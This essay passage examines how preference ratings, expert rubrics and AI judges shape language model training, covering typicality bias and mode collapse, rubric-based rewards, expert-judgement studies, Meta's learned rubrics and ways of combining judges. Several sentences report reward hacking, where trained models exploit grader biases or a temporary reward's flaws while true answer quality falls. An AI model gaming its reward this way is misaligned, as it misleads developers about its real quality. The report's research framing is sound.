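Pooled ratings may also make models more predictable. Researchers call it "mode collapse" when a model gives nearly the same answer every time even though many others would do, such as a story with the same opening and character names. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to raters' tendency to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They relate this bias to established findings in cognitive psychology and report finding it in preference datasets.

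*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to prefer the response that a base model (one trained only to predict text) would have been more likely to write, even when the two responses are equally correct.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect in the last stage of training, where the language model trades a higher reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting version. Suppose several story openings are equally good, and the reward differs only by α times the logarithm of how likely each opening was at the start. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is:

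final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

With an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 5.

| Story opening | Probability before training | Raters who prefer the familiar opening to this one | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | – | 92% |
| Less common | 30% | 55% | 7% |
| Unusual | 20% | 59% | 1% |

Raters in this example choose the familiar opening over the unusual one only 59% of the time, yet the unusual one almost disappears. Adding raters doesn't help if they share the bias, and a reward model that captures their preferences perfectly will reproduce it. Like the pharmacist whose ratings made up 10% of a pool, a skilled reader who values the unusual opening narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

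Experts might also prefer familiar text, though Chakrabarty and colleagues' study provides some evidence that not all do. Its MFA-trained readers marked down excerpts that looked machine-written.

Raters' taste probably explains only part of the uniformity in models' output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews earlier work in which training on example answers preserved variety and later training on preferences reduced it. After the preference training, models gave answers with only one meaning to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. This suggests that preference training contributes to uniformity, but some of it could be an improvement, because a factual question may have only one correct answer. The same review describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to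 3,053 stories in its training data, a cause unrelated to how raters voted.

Uniformity isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can also be more varied than the human writing they imitate, and that training on examples can correct too much or too little variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that keep rare but high-quality responses in the preference data or reward novelty directly. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, which requires no training. Someone still has to recognise which of the unusual answers is good.

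### Skill without a vote

A developer can ask an expert what a good response must contain, instead of asking which response is better. The expert writes a rubric, a checklist for one prompt or type of prompt, and an AI grader checks each new response against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes using the result of this check as the reward in training. It argues that reward models built from preferences tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and the biases of individual raters.

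In a simple version, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight of all of them. Ines might write this rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen and paracetamol together:

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts paracetamol in cold remedies towards the daily limit | 5 | Met | Not met |
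| Gives the limit as 4 grams a day | 3 | Met | Met |
| Leaves out unnecessary material | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The three raters who preferred Response 2 no longer outvote her. Her knowledge also applies to every response the model writes to this question during training, most of which no person will read. Real rubrics can be very specific. One criterion in a tax-case rubric by the data company Scale AI was whether the answer explained that the "true object" of a service was counting inventory, not processing data.

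Writing such rubrics has become an industry. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on AI training data, Dwarkesh estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write rubrics and example answers and explain their reasoning. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) argue for expert rubrics on the grounds that simple automatic checks can't assess answers that depend on context. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert data.

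Scale AI, which sells training data, reports that a rubric-trained model scored 0.3194 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, 28% higher than the 0.2489 scored by a model whose reward was an AI judge's overall rating. The comparison involved no human votes, so it doesn't show that expert rubrics beat pooled ratings. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them.

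The weak point is the grader. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed either the response or the criterion and found that AI judges often failed to change their verdicts to match. The researchers could also partly predict the verdicts from the rubric's wording alone. If Ines's grader behaves like this, it may mark her first criterion as met because a response mentions cold remedies, whatever the response says about them. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, warn that training can exploit a particular grader's biases. A September 2026 post by Scale Labs describes graders that kept awarding higher scores while the true quality of the answers fell.

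A rubric also covers only the mistakes its author foresaw, but skilled raters can correct others by editing the response. Suppose Ines corrects the sentence about cold remedies in Response 2. The developer can train the language model on her version, or make a preference pair in which her version is preferred to the original. Both versions have the same headings and friendly tone, so the reward model can learn the preference only from the sentence she changed. But if the developer pools this pair with thousands of crowd ratings, the crowd's choices can still outweigh it.

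Experts can also give written comments. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a few of these comments to build a temporary reward from a language model. They train a model against that reward until it begins to exploit the reward's flaws, then collect new comments on its latest answers and update the reward. Experts therefore spend their time on mistakes that earlier comments didn't cover.

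All of these methods still require choosing an expert. If ten pharmacists write different rubrics for the same question, the developer has to combine them, and a vote on which criteria to include could remove a criterion that only one pharmacist thought of.

### What experts can't write down

Ines can state her reason in a sentence, but a good judge of business ideas or fiction may not be able to. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, score business proposals the way each of nine experts had. The experts had an average of 6.4 years' experience in language technology research or the IT industry. They scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness, and described their professional background, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples.

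The researchers used model editing, which changes a small part of the model, to add information about each expert. When they added an expert's background and a few scored examples, the model reproduced between 20% and 39% of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points. When the researchers also added the expert's reasoning, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

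Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described reasons that occurred to them later. Both explanations are plausible, but the 8-billion-parameter model may simply be bad at applying written criteria. It matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time. Random guessing would do better on a five-point or ten-point scale, so the model must have been systematically wrong, for example by scoring too generously.

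Examples worked better than descriptions. When Lin and colleagues showed the model a few of an expert's scores in the prompt, without changing the model itself, its accuracy rose for all nine experts. For the second expert, it rose from 23% to 44%.

The experts' own standards also seemed to change. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that expert judgement changes over time. They don't say how many scores they collected the second time, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. One-point changes could also be momentary error, in which case it would make more sense to average an expert's repeated scores than to conclude that the expert's standards had changed.

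Written guidance from a skilled person can be very useful for other tasks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from the technology company Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design tests for other AI systems. Lower scores meant a harder and more useful test. Working alone, the agent produced a test on which one model scored 90. The score fell to 84.4 when a human researcher gave the agent a one-sentence brief, and to 43.5 with a detailed specification and selected source material. The first figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the agent chose its own subject when it worked alone, but the detail clearly helped. It may be easier to tell an agent what to build than to explain why one proposal deserves a 3 and another a 4.

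### Learning a rubric from expert work

The same Meta paper presents a way to train on expert judgement without asking experts to explain it, by inferring the rubric from what they have written. The details are in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report about the research blog in which Meta announced the work that September.

The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had an AI model write a replacement of similar length. AI judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved. When GPT-5.6 wrote an ordinary rubric for each task, the replacement won every time. These rubrics rewarded broad coverage and smooth prose, and penalised human authors for things they had deliberately left out. If the replacements were worse, a developer who trained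 a model on these rubrics would be rewarding the qualities that made them worse.

Meta's method revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' text scores higher than the model's. It then trains a model on the new rubrics and looks for weaknesses in what that model writes. In an early test with 52 sections, the human text on held-out papers went from scoring an average of 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it over seven rounds of revision.

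This method draws on the skill in finished work, so raters don't have to notice what makes the writing good. But it assumes that the published section is better, and revising a rubric until the human text wins could reward any feature that separates people's writing from a model's, whether or not that feature makes the human text good.

Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, on the learned rubrics. On a scale where human writing scores 10, its best version scored 9.6 for sections of papers, on the least favourable of three rubrics. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. For Wikipedia articles it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta partly blames the AI judge it used in training. Meta's own method produced the rubrics used for these scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may favour their model.

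The human evidence is 38 judgements. Researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18. Story readers preferred the trained model's version 19 times out of 20. One of the researchers, Jason Weston, claimed on social media that they had "solved the AI slop problem" ("slop" is a common word for bland machine-written text).

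The samples are small, but results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the judgements were independent, 16 out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 99%. Researchers are also well placed to judge what the introductions to their own papers need. But the trained model was compared only with an untrained one, which is easy to beat. A model trained on ordinary rubrics or on crowd ratings might have beaten it too. The 38 judgements therefore support the claim that this training improved the writing, but not the claim that aligning the rubrics with experts caused the improvement.

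In their study of fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a model trained on an author's complete works can learn something that skilled readers value. But this study, too, leaves open how that model would have compared with one trained on pooled votes.

### One model, differently combined scores

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing aggregation directly in *Judging the Judges*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with rubrics for medical and scientific questions, and changed only how the reward was produced. They used five AI judges instead of human raters. The choice of judge alone substantially changed the trained model's scores, and training on a plain average of several judges' scores worked no better than training on the best single judge's scores. This resembles the hypothetical panel, where one expert was right more often than the majority of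 five.

They then tried a more careful combination. It gave more weight to more confident judges, measured by the probabilities they assigned to their own scores, and excluded responses from training if the judges disagreed strongly about them. This combination beat each individual judge on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The success of the second step doesn't necessarily contradict the case for keeping dissent, because leaving out a disputed response is less harmful than giving it the majority's label. If the majority is wrong, the model learns nothing from the response instead of learning a mistake. But the model also misses whatever a judge who was right could have taught it, and how often that happened can't be determined from benchmark averages. Confidence may also work better as a weight for these AI judges than for people such as Ada, who was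 confidently wrong about cold remedies.

Gooding and Mansoor did vary human ratings, but their experiment stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show what a language model trained on those scores would write.

A full test with people would combine both designs. The developer would collect several ratings per pair, including some from raters with proven skill. It would then train one language model on majority labels and another on labels that give the skilled raters more weight. Skilled judges who had supplied none of the ratings would compare the two models' answers blind, and the developer would report separate results for questions that the crowd tends to get wrong. The difference between the two models would probably be smaller than the one between Meta's trained and untrained models. If the judges preferred one model 55% of the time, the developer would need nearly 800 comparisons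 to have a good chance of detecting that preference.
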